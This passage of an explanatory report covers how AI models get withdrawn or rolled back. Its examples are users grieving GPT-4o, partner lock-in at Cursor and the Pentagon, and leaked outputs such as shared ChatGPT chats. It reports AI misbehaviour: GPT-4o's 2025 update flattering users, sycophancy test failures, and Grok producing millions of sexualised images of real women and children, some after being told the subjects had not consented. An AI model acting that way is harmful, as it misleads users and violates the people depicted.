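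A more serious limit of all these studies is that everyone in the samples had chosen to post about GPT-4o, and nearly all of them used a protest hashtag or wrote in the first two days. Wu's 6,270 accounts were fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time of the removal. People who adapted easily to GPT-5 had little reason to use #keep4o, and someone badly hurt by the change may not have wanted to write about it in public. People also write for an audience, as Lai points out, and may dramatise what they feel. The studies are good evidence that these kinds of dependence exist, but they can't show how common any of them is among users.

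### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were colder. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim by giving the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 ten-turn conversations, including ones about a panic attack, a recent bereavement and a lonely retiree who talks to the chatbot every day. Each model went through every conversation five times, producing 2,100 answers in total. A language model then scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

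| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant (p = 0.115), which doesn't prove that the models are equal. But a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts GPT-5-mini between 0.13 points below GPT-4o and 0.33 above it, so a large decline on this scale is unlikely. The other two differences were significant. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising that someone was in danger, and more willing to give advice that, under the scoring rules, only professionals should give.

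The scale may not measure what users missed. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to appear at the top. Keeman and Keeman scored the answers with a commercial tool that the first author's company sells, and nobody has yet validated it against human experts. They also tested GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation, through the API, whereas ChatGPT had replaced GPT-4o with the full GPT-5, running with ChatGPT's own instructions. Most importantly, a scripted ten-turn conversation can only show how a model treats a new user, while the protesters were comparing a new model with one they had talked to for months. Even if they were wrong about empathy, they could be right that they had lost something.

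The test also gives a reason against keeping GPT-4o. In one conversation, a 17-year-old tells the chatbot about cutting themselves. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. These averages come from only five runs. A user like this might depend on a chatbot for support, and could be harmed either by losing the old model or by continuing to use it.

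### Companion apps

People have reacted in similar ways to the loss of AI companions. In 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play. This was a small technical change, closer to Google's pause on pictures of people than to the withdrawal of a whole model. Lai describes a case study by Ciriello and colleagues (2024) in which users experienced the removal as equivalent to the death of their companion and expressed grief and betrayal. The share of a product that a provider switches off is therefore a poor guide to how much users will lose.

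A Harvard Business School study that Keeman and Keeman summarise suggests why. Replika users said they were more satisfied with their relationship with the chatbot than with most of their human relationships, including close friendships. Only close family ranked higher. About 37% called their Replika a partner. The figures show how strong attachment can become among people inclined to it, but these users had sought out a companionship app, so the figures are weak evidence about the much larger number of people who use ChatGPT for emails and homework.

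Banks found that users of Soulmate, another companion app, described its complete shutdown as deletion, departure or death. Lai recounts that users who thought their companion could be moved sometimes tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to that one app mourned it as dead.

Few #keep4o posts in August mentioned moving elsewhere, and alternatives were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret. Lai infers from this that users considered their companion inseparable from OpenAI's platform. That may be true of many, but people who had successfully moved would have had less reason to post under the hashtag.

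### Skills after AI assistance

The best evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the AI and 40.4% without it.

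Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced Polish endoscopists did without AI, before and after AI became a routine part of their work. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the patients in the two periods were similar, about 60 fewer people in every 1,000 examined had an adenoma detected.

But the patients may not have been similar. If doctors increasingly reserved the AI for people at higher risk, the examinations without it would have found fewer adenomas even with no change in anyone's skill. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal from a single before-and-after study, which doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

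A Norwegian trial came closer to testing what happens when a provider removes a system. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, rather than those in which they found an adenoma.

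| Examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with the AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they had it. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work. They suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone.

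This is plausible, but the trial doesn't establish it. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and the researchers think some may have been reluctant to use it. Doctors who never relied on the AI would have lost little skill by using it. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the 95% confidence interval extends down to a detection rate of about 23%, which would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all the doctors in that group were gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden some loss.

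Trainee doctors who learn with the AI switched on may never fully acquire the skill that older colleagues could recover through practice. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of randomised trials, notes that none of the trials tested doctors afterwards without AI.

How far this applies to chatbots is uncertain, because finding polyps is a narrow visual skill, unlike planning an essay or settling a quarrel. The #keep4o posts can't show whether chatbot users lose skills, because people often don't notice when they have lost one.

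### What notice and substitutes can change

GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT shows that a model can be withdrawn even when users depend on it. OpenAI failed to remove it in August and succeeded six months later, although its most loyal users had had even longer to get attached. By then, most people had moved to newer models, which OpenAI had changed to address some of their complaints. The 15 days' notice probably mattered less than the 190 days after GPT-5 became the default, when paying users could try the new models and return to GPT-4o if they were dissatisfied.

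Anthropic had already removed a well-loved model with more warning. In May 2025 it announced that it would retire three Claude 3 models, and it shut off access two months later. Platformer reports that about 200 people then held a funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse. This fits the same pattern, but it is weak evidence about notice by itself because far fewer people used Claude than ChatGPT.

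A completed retirement shows that the provider can withstand the consequences, but users may still be hurt by the loss. In Wu's data, daily posts peaked around the final retirement in February, above the previous August's high. This may not mean that more people objected, because protesters by then had an established hashtag and months of practice, and the data count posts rather than people. Still, neither advance notice nor the new personality settings had satisfied the most committed users.

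The average harm from withdrawing a model can fall sharply while the worst individual losses stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a million users is withdrawn without warning. Adjusting takes 950,000 of them an hour each and takes 49,000 who have built routines around it 20 hours each, or 1.93 million hours in total. The remaining 1,000 lose their main source of emotional support. A few months' overlap with a good substitute could save most of those hours, because people would learn the new model while the old one still worked, but it might do very little for the last 1,000.

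None of these studies followed attached users over time to learn how long their grief lasted or whether their health suffered, so the size of the remaining harm is unknown. It deserves more attention than the 0.1% figure alone would justify, because the people still choosing GPT-4o after six months probably included many of its most dependent users. Lai proposes that providers plan for the end of a model with archives, optional access to older versions, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. These measures would be most useful to people who can think of their companion as something that can move between models.

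Giving users notice before reversing the deployment of a faulty model prolongs the harm it does. Platformer argues that people deserve at least several months' warning, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Many faults are far from catastrophic but still do damage every day. In the exposure formula, each day of notice delays the reversal by a day, so if a fault costs users $10,000 a day, 15 days' notice costs them $150,000.

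A provider can try to avoid this by correcting only the riskiest uses. OpenAI did something similar when it began moving sensitive ChatGPT conversations to other models but kept GPT-4o available for the rest. Dependent users disliked that too. Of the posts in Wu's sample that made a demand, 21% opposed this switching or other interventions in the model's behaviour, and 12% asked for a fairer transition to new models.

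A provider can act quickly more easily if users already know the substitute, as they did in the April rollback. If it keeps an earlier model available beside each new one, it can withdraw the new one on the day it finds a fault, without moving users to a model they don't know. It has to pay for the extra machines and keep checking that the older model is safe. The arrangement also works only while users remember the older model, so it gives less protection with every month they spend on the new one.

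## Partner lock-in

Partner lock-in is a company's dependence on a model it has built into its own product. An individual user can switch to another model the same day, while a company may first need to change software, repeat tests, seek approvals and warn its customers. Lock-in attracts less attention than the protests of GPT-4o's users did, but it can keep a model in service for months after its provider has begun to retire it.

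### How a company becomes tied to a model

A partner usually uses a model through the provider's API, a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another and what form the answers take. Each request names a model and includes the input text and settings, such as how much the model should reason before it answers.

An insurer that uses a model to sort letters about claims first needs software that works with the model's API. This software is often the easiest part to change later. According to TecAdmin's developer guide, *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026*, most programs that use these models need only a new model name before OpenAI shuts the old models down in its API. Others need more work because two of the recommended replacements don't support GPT-5's "minimal" reasoning setting, and one of those two can use outside tools only through a different part of the API.

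The new model may also cost more. GPT-5 mini is a small model suited to sorting and summarising text in bulk. OpenAI recommends replacing it with GPT-6.1 Terra, which by TecAdmin's figures costs four times as much for the text it reads and two and a half times as much for the text it writes. If the insurer sends a billion tokens (words or parts of words) a month and gets 200 million back, its monthly bill rises from $650 to $2,000. TecAdmin suggests trying the cheaper GPT-6 Luna first. Luna would cut the bill to $200, but the insurer has to test whether it sorts the letters well enough.

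The insurer's prompts are harder to move because its staff have fitted them to one model. They may have added a warning to check for injuries mentioned near the end of a long letter, and another model might take that too literally and mark every letter urgent. Some partners also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. When OpenAI shuts down a model, fine-tuned versions of it stop working the same day. OpenAI says that from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to start new training through its self-service platform, so they won't be able to repeat the work on a newer model there.

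Tests and approvals also tie the insurer to one version. If its risk committee approved that version after checking it on 5,000 old letters, a new version needs a new check. Contracts may entitle the insurer to several months' notice and require it to answer its own clients within two days. Those clients, such as brokers, will have arranged their work around the sorted letters, so changing the model affects companies the provider has never dealt with.

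Economists call the expense of such a move a switching cost. In *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer say that a product has switching costs if customers buy it repeatedly and find it costly to change from one seller to another. These costs can keep customers with an early choice even after a better seller appears. Their main interest was prices and competition, but the same reasoning applies to safety. If moving costs the insurer $60,000 and a fault in the model costs it $2,000 a month, the move takes 30 months to pay for itself. The insurer may therefore stay even if misfiled letters cost claimants $20,000 a month, because it doesn't bear those losses.

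### Withdrawing a model and leaving one

A provider withdrawing a model faces different difficulties from a partner leaving it. A provider that runs its own servers can cut partners off within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But it may hesitate because doing so would break contracts, require refunds, or harm people who rely on the partner's product. For example, if the insurer's letters go unsorted, an injured claimant may wait another week for money. These concerns mostly delay the provider's decision.

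Partner lock-in is hard to undo because moving to a replacement takes work. If the provider waits for its partners to finish moving before it switches the model off, the reversal takes effect later. If a partner wants to leave, its customers remain exposed to the fault until the replacement is ready.

A provider can act on weaker evidence when its partners are well prepared, just as it can when the reversal is more precise. For example, a suspected fault might cost the public $10,000 a day if it is real. If switching the model off would cost unprepared partners $8,000 a day, the provider needs to be at least 80% sure of the fault. If the partners have a tested substitute and would lose only $1,000 a day, the provider needs to be only 10% sure.

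Rollbacks also don't affect partners that request a dated version of a model, which stays the same when the provider updates its own products. Software that used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o should have been unaffected by the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users. But a dated version also keeps its faults, and the partner has to switch to another version to get any fix.

### The staggered retirement of GPT-4o

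Businesses kept GPT-4o much longer than consumers did. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could use it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up with a customer's own instructions. OpenAI then moved these to newer models automatically. The API did not change in February, and OpenAI did not announce until 14 October that it would remove the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027.

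| Form of GPT-4o | Actual or planned end of access | Days after it left ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model in ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 0 |
| Standard deployments on Microsoft's Azure cloud | 31 March 2026 | 46 |
| Custom GPTs on business and education plans | 3 April 2026 | 49 |
| Several audio and search previews in the API | 23 July 2026 | 160 |
| Remaining dated text versions in the API | 14 January 2027 | 335 |

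The July date comes from an email that a user posted in the OpenAI Developer Community's *Deprecation notice*. The Azure date comes from a forum answer on Microsoft Learn (2026) to a customer who asked which retirement date applied to a live product. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own schedule, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. A provider that withdraws a faulty model has to make sure every company that resells it withdraws it too.

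OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It gave exactly six months for GPT-5 but only three for the last versions of GPT-4o, and it doesn't explain the difference. Developers had some warning when GPT-4o was retired from ChatGPT, though OpenAI told them then that nothing was changing in the API. OpenAI's help pages could also mislead business customers. For example, *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT, then lists it among the older models that an administrator can switch on.

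OpenAI chose to let partners keep GPT-4o for 335 days, so that figure doesn't show how fast it could have removed the model. The retirement was not an emergency, and OpenAI's policy allows much shorter notice when safety requires it. The January date may not be final for everyone, since OpenAI says some developers may be able to reserve dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown.

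Providers also differ in what happens to partners who miss the date. OpenAI's API returns an error. Google planned to redirect requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027*. In a safety reversal, redirecting requests moves every partner at once, including those who ignored the emails, but it also puts a model they have never tested into their products. The insurer would notice an error within hours because unsorted letters would pile up, whereas a new model could misfile letters for weeks before anyone noticed.

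### OpenAI's planned break with Cursor

In August 2026, OpenAI decided to cut off Cursor, a large partner that makes a tool for writing code. Cursor had offered OpenAI's models for nearly four years when Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought it. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end the contract because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, which it accused other Musk companies of breaking. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days after the announcement, which it said was the longest notice the contract provided. It also said that Cursor would get no new models.

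OpenAI never carried out the shutoff. On 12 November, it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and gives Grok Build access to the newest ones, including Astra, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

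This was a commercial decision about a partner's new owner, not a response to a fault in a model. The 76 days were the planned time for an orderly separation under one contract, and the companies never separated. OpenAI might have acted much sooner in a safety emergency.

Cursor was fairly well prepared to lose OpenAI. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5% of its users' traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. He had reason to play down the loss during a negotiation, but Cursor did offer several other companies' models. Programmers who wanted OpenAI's models could also have connected Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* says this would have worked for chat and some agent tasks but not for autocomplete, background agents or automations,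 the features most closely integrated into the product.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In the US Defense Department's break with Anthropic, the partner was much more dependent and was the one that left. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and its Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a Reuters report in Military Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). As with Cursor, the dispute was over terms of use. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and gave the department six months from 27 February 2026 to phase out its products.

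CBS News obtained a Pentagon memo of 6 March that ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Contractors had to stop using them on defence work by the same deadline. Only the department's chief information officer could grant an exception, and only for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists".

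Reuters' sources described nearly all the same ties as in the insurer's case, but on a larger scale. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. One source said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software. Developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. An official said staff were already doing some of this work by hand in Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

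Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said it was "really hard" for most of them to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain (Reuters, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*). Some might not know, for instance, whether their software contained open-source code from Anthropic.

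The department missed its late-August deadline. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that it had moved about 90% of the work, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael had said that Maven moved "months ago". But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that several people told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department was still using Claude the week before the October statement. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and Michael was defending his department's progress, so it is hard to say when Maven switched.

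The 220 days are well short of Saunders's estimate. The department may have hurried its certifications, or he may have had harder cases in mind. Some of the delay was not technical. In March, some staff were putting off the change because they preferred Claude, and one agency's chief information officer was moving slowly in the hope of a settlement. A partner that believed its model was dangerous would presumably try harder. But the department was at war with Iran and using Claude in its operations, which would make changing software riskier than usual.

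Integrating the model less closely would have made it easier to remove but also less useful. An official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, had no API access, so staff could not build agents on it or connect it to their email. The official estimated that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home.

The department's power to exclude Anthropic remains in dispute. On 27 August a federal judge in California rejected its use of one of the two laws it had relied on, and a permanent injunction now blocks that designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The department can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems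 and its contractors' defence work, though contractors have to remove it only once a contracting officer directs them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

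### What could speed up a separation

A suspension clause lets a provider stop service immediately under stated conditions. OpenAI's notice policy includes a broad one, which waives the minimum notice periods where "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". The policy doesn't define those concerns, so OpenAI can act on new kinds of faults, but partners have little idea of when it might. Such a clause removes the provider's fear of breaking a contract but doesn't help partners whose products suddenly stop working.

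A provider can also keep notice short while a model is new. OpenAI may retire models with "preview" in their names with as little as two weeks' notice, and it advises partners against building critical products on them unless they can move quickly. This keeps an early release easy to reverse if partners take the advice. The case of the customer on Microsoft's forum, who had a live product and six weeks left, suggests that some partners don't follow retirement schedules closely.

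Large customers may refuse to give a provider this power. Safety engineers may consider it necessary, but a military customer may see it as a supplier's control over its equipment. The appeals court accepted that Claude was a supply chain risk partly because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version built for government use once it was deployed. If a provider can't reach a model running on a military network, it probably can't roll it back either, and has to persuade the customer to do it.

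These cases better support using several suppliers, though comparing two organisations can't prove much. Cursor, which already offered other companies' models, stood to lose a twentieth of its traffic. Michael called it a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", whichever company had made it, and the department now uses models from several companies. But each extra supplier needs its own prompts, tests and approvals. If certifying one model takes a year, certifying two takes more staff or time. Many partners will sensibly prepare a second supplier only for work that can't stop.

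A second supplier is also of little use if nobody has tested the switch. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before moving live traffic. TecAdmin recommends storing the model's name in a single setting, so changing it takes one edit. The insurer could go further by sending one letter in a hundred to its second model every day and having a clerk compare the results. It would then learn about a rejected setting or an outdated prompt before an emergency. None of the separations described above shows how many days such rehearsals would save. They can reveal technical problems, but the Pentagon's staff also delayed because they thought the alternatives were worse.

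### When the fallback is less safe

Those staff may have been right about some tasks. One contractor told Reuters that Grok, a model from Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that Grok was faster than both. These are all opinions from people with a stake in the change, and none of them measures safety.

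Measured differences between models can be large. With ordinary prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the *FIGS* tests of sycophancy more than twice as often as GPT-6 Astra. A health advice service that fell back from Astra to Gemini because of a fault in Astra's coding could end up flattering far more patients. An older model from the same provider may have the same fault as the model it replaces, or lack safeguards added later. Attackers can also exploit a weak fallback by causing errors until the partner's software switches to it.

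This changes the earlier calculation, in which the suspected fault would cost $10,000 a day if real and prepared partners would lose $1,000 a day by switching. If the fallback's own mistakes would cost another $3,000 a day, the provider needs to be at least 40% sure of the fault before withdrawing the model, up from 10%. If those mistakes would cost more than $9,000 a day, withdrawing the model does more harm than good even when the fault is certain, at least if partners switch to that fallback automatically.

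Some work can wait. The insurer could have clerks read the letters that mention injuries and leave the rest for a few days, which is slow but doesn't require a new model. A hospital that uses a model to warn of dangerous drug combinations has less time, and should test its fallback on the same dangerous cases as its main model. It also has to repeat those tests after each update to either model, because the update may change which one is safer.

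## Outputs, data and model weights already in other hands

When the insurer replaces a faulty model, the letters the old one misfiled stay misfiled until a clerk finds them, even if the new model sorts correctly. Every reversal has this limit, because a provider has to ask other people to delete or correct what is on their computers. How well this works depends on how many copies exist, whether anyone can find them, and how much harm a single missed copy can do.

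Generated text and images are usually the easiest to recover, provided they are still on a website whose owner will take them down. Disclosed private data is harder, because people who have read it still know it after the page is deleted. When an AI agent acts in another organisation's systems, such as by placing an order or deleting a file, only that organisation can undo the action, if it can be undone at all. Published weights are the hardest to recover, because anyone with a surviving copy can use it to produce new text or images and can copy it again.

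This order is approximate. A fake nude picture that thousands of people have saved may be harder to recover than a private letter that reached one honest stranger.

### Grok's edited photographs

xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on the social network X. At the end of December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of other people, and Grok posted the results where everyone could see them. Interest grew sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture by Grok of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many of the requests were to undress women and children in real photographs.

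X restricted the feature in two steps. It first limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Grok's account announced this limit on 9 January, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, while Conger and colleagues date the limit to 8 January. On 14 January, X said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to DW.

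xAI first restricted Grok's image tools to subscribers. Like a usage cap, this reduced the number of people who could make images, regardless of what they wanted to make. xAI said the restriction would prevent anonymous abuse, since subscribers leave payment details. But subscribers could still undress people in images for another five days, and Engadget complained in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that X had merely turned the problem into a premium feature.

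Even so, the share of images made by Grok's account that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half between 25 December and 1 January to less than 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The number of such images must have fallen further than their share, because the subscriber limit had also reduced the total. Most of the fall probably came before X announced its ban on 14 January, so X may have added filters earlier without announcing them.

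After the ban, Grok's account on X mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, which AI Forensics found could produce much more explicit pictures than the account. Reuters found in early February that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users warned that the subjects had not consented, according to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok*.

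### Counting what was already public

The New York Times reporters led by Conger estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted before the restrictions, and so did the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023.

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
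| What counted | Sexual images of women | Men, women or children in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids |
| Share that counted | At least 41% | 65% |
| All images posted | 4.4 million in nine days | 4.6 million in eleven days |
| Estimated sexualised images | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to decide whether each picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI to sort its sample of 20,000 images. It counted 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied that share to all 4.6 million images.

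CCDH's 65% comes from a random sample of 20,000, so its sampling error is less than one percentage point. The definition CCDH used affects that figure far more. Neither estimate is a count of victims, and CCDH didn't look at the requests behind the images, so its three million may include pictures of imaginary people on a beach as well as photographs of real women that strangers had altered.

CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it was scaled up from only 101 images found in the sample. Even if the software had labelled every image correctly, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error.

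Three million images in eleven days is about 270,000 a day. The residual harm grew with the exposure time, so closing the feature a day earlier would have prevented a great many images. Closing it did not remove the images already online. Gilmour (2026), in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*, reports that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children were still public in posts on X on 15 January, a day after the ban. CCDH also found that after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it, so deleting a post can leave the image file on the server.

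X could have removed these files, since they were on a service it controlled. Grok's account had posted them all, so X had a complete list of what to check. Software similar to CCDH's could have picked out the pictures for staff to review. X said that it removes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual nudity, and a check a month later might have found fewer than 29. But X could not delete pictures that people had saved to their phones or posted on other sites.

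Months later, WIRED found dozens of highly sexualised deepfakes behind public links on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. People had shared some of the links on X just days before. The site hides the dates of its images, so the deepfakes could be new or left over from January.

### When a whole site closes

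Closing a website that hosts such pictures doesn't necessarily reduce how much people share them. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual fakes of real people, had 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. It shut down in May 2025 after a company it relied on cut off service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which banned publishing intimate images without consent.

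In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three other forums. They estimated how many sexual fakes people would have posted on each one if nothing had happened. For this they used a synthetic control, a weighted average of other kinds of pornography on the same forum that had closely followed the weekly number of fakes before May. No forum had a lasting drop in posts or requests for fakes below the estimate, and all three had lasting increases.

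On one forum the increase began before the site closed, so the closure can't explain all of it. AI image tools were also improving in 2025, which could have increased the number of fakes without affecting other pornography. Because the study counted new posts and didn't trace the 43,000 videos, it is good evidence that people went on making and sharing fakes, but not that they had moved the old ones.

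The people in the pictures now have mostly legal options. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, faces more than a dozen lawsuits from individuals over Grok's images, and Virginia and Oregon sued it on 23 November. The states want damages, penalties and court orders to make the company stop breaking their laws. In a British case brought by the lawmaker Jess Asato, the company argues that obviously fictitious images can't breach anyone's privacy. Claimants who win may receive money, but no court can find every copy of the images.

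### Shared ChatGPT conversations

ChatGPT users can share a conversation by creating a link to it. OpenAI puts the conversation on a web page that normally only people with the link will find. In summer 2025, the window for creating a link had a checkbox that made the chat discoverable. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*, a note under the checkbox explained that this allowed the chat to appear in web searches. If the user ticked the box, a search engine could copy the conversation into its index, the store of pages it searches, and show it to strangers.

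OpenAI pointed out, in a statement quoted in Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025), that users had to make two choices before a ChatGPT conversation became searchable. Many people evidently misunderstood the second choice. Willison (2025) wrote in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences* that a material number of users had made private chats public by accident. Someone who wants to send a recipe to a friend may tick any box that seems necessary to get the link.

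On 30 July, Fast Company reported that conversations about subjects such as physical abuse and mental health were appearing in Google's results. The addresses of shared chats all began the same way, so anyone could find many of them by searching for that part. The next day, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option because it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. OpenAI disabled it on the morning of Friday, 1 August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*.

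That was two days after the report, but the full exposure time is unknown because it is unclear when the option first appeared. The number of conversations is also uncertain. The Washington Times (2025) says Fast Company's search found nearly 4,500, while CPO Magazine attributes a figure of more than 100,000 to the same report. The smaller number may be what one search returned, and the larger one may include pages found in other ways. OpenAI could have used its records of who had ticked the box to determine the number and warn those users.

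Removing the checkbox stopped more conversations from becoming searchable but left the existing ones in place. OpenAI could delete the shared pages from its servers, and users could delete their own links. Google and other companies controlled the copies in their search indexes, and OpenAI began working to have those cleared. None of this affected text that readers had already saved, and nobody can count those copies.

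A single reader may be enough to cause the harm. Fortune (2025) noted that the conversations did not directly identify users, but that several contained details that could help someone work out who they were. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT how to leave a violent husband, and mentions her town, her job and the date she plans to go. If Google drops the page within a week, most people who might have seen it never will, but the removal doesn't protect her if her husband has already read it.

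A leak of private data is less serious when the owner can make the data useless. If the conversation had contained a password, she could have changed it in a minute, and nobody would have needed to find the copies. She can also change her departure date, but not her medical history. A provider that discovers a leak should therefore tell the people affected at once, even while it is still trying to remove the pages, because they may be able to limit the damage in ways the provider can't.

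### The model Microsoft tried to take back

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, a language model, and deleted them a few hours later. They apologised on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, and said they had not released a model for months, were unfamiliar with the new process, and had accidentally skipped a required test for toxicity (abusive or otherwise offensive output). They promised to complete the test quickly and release the model again.

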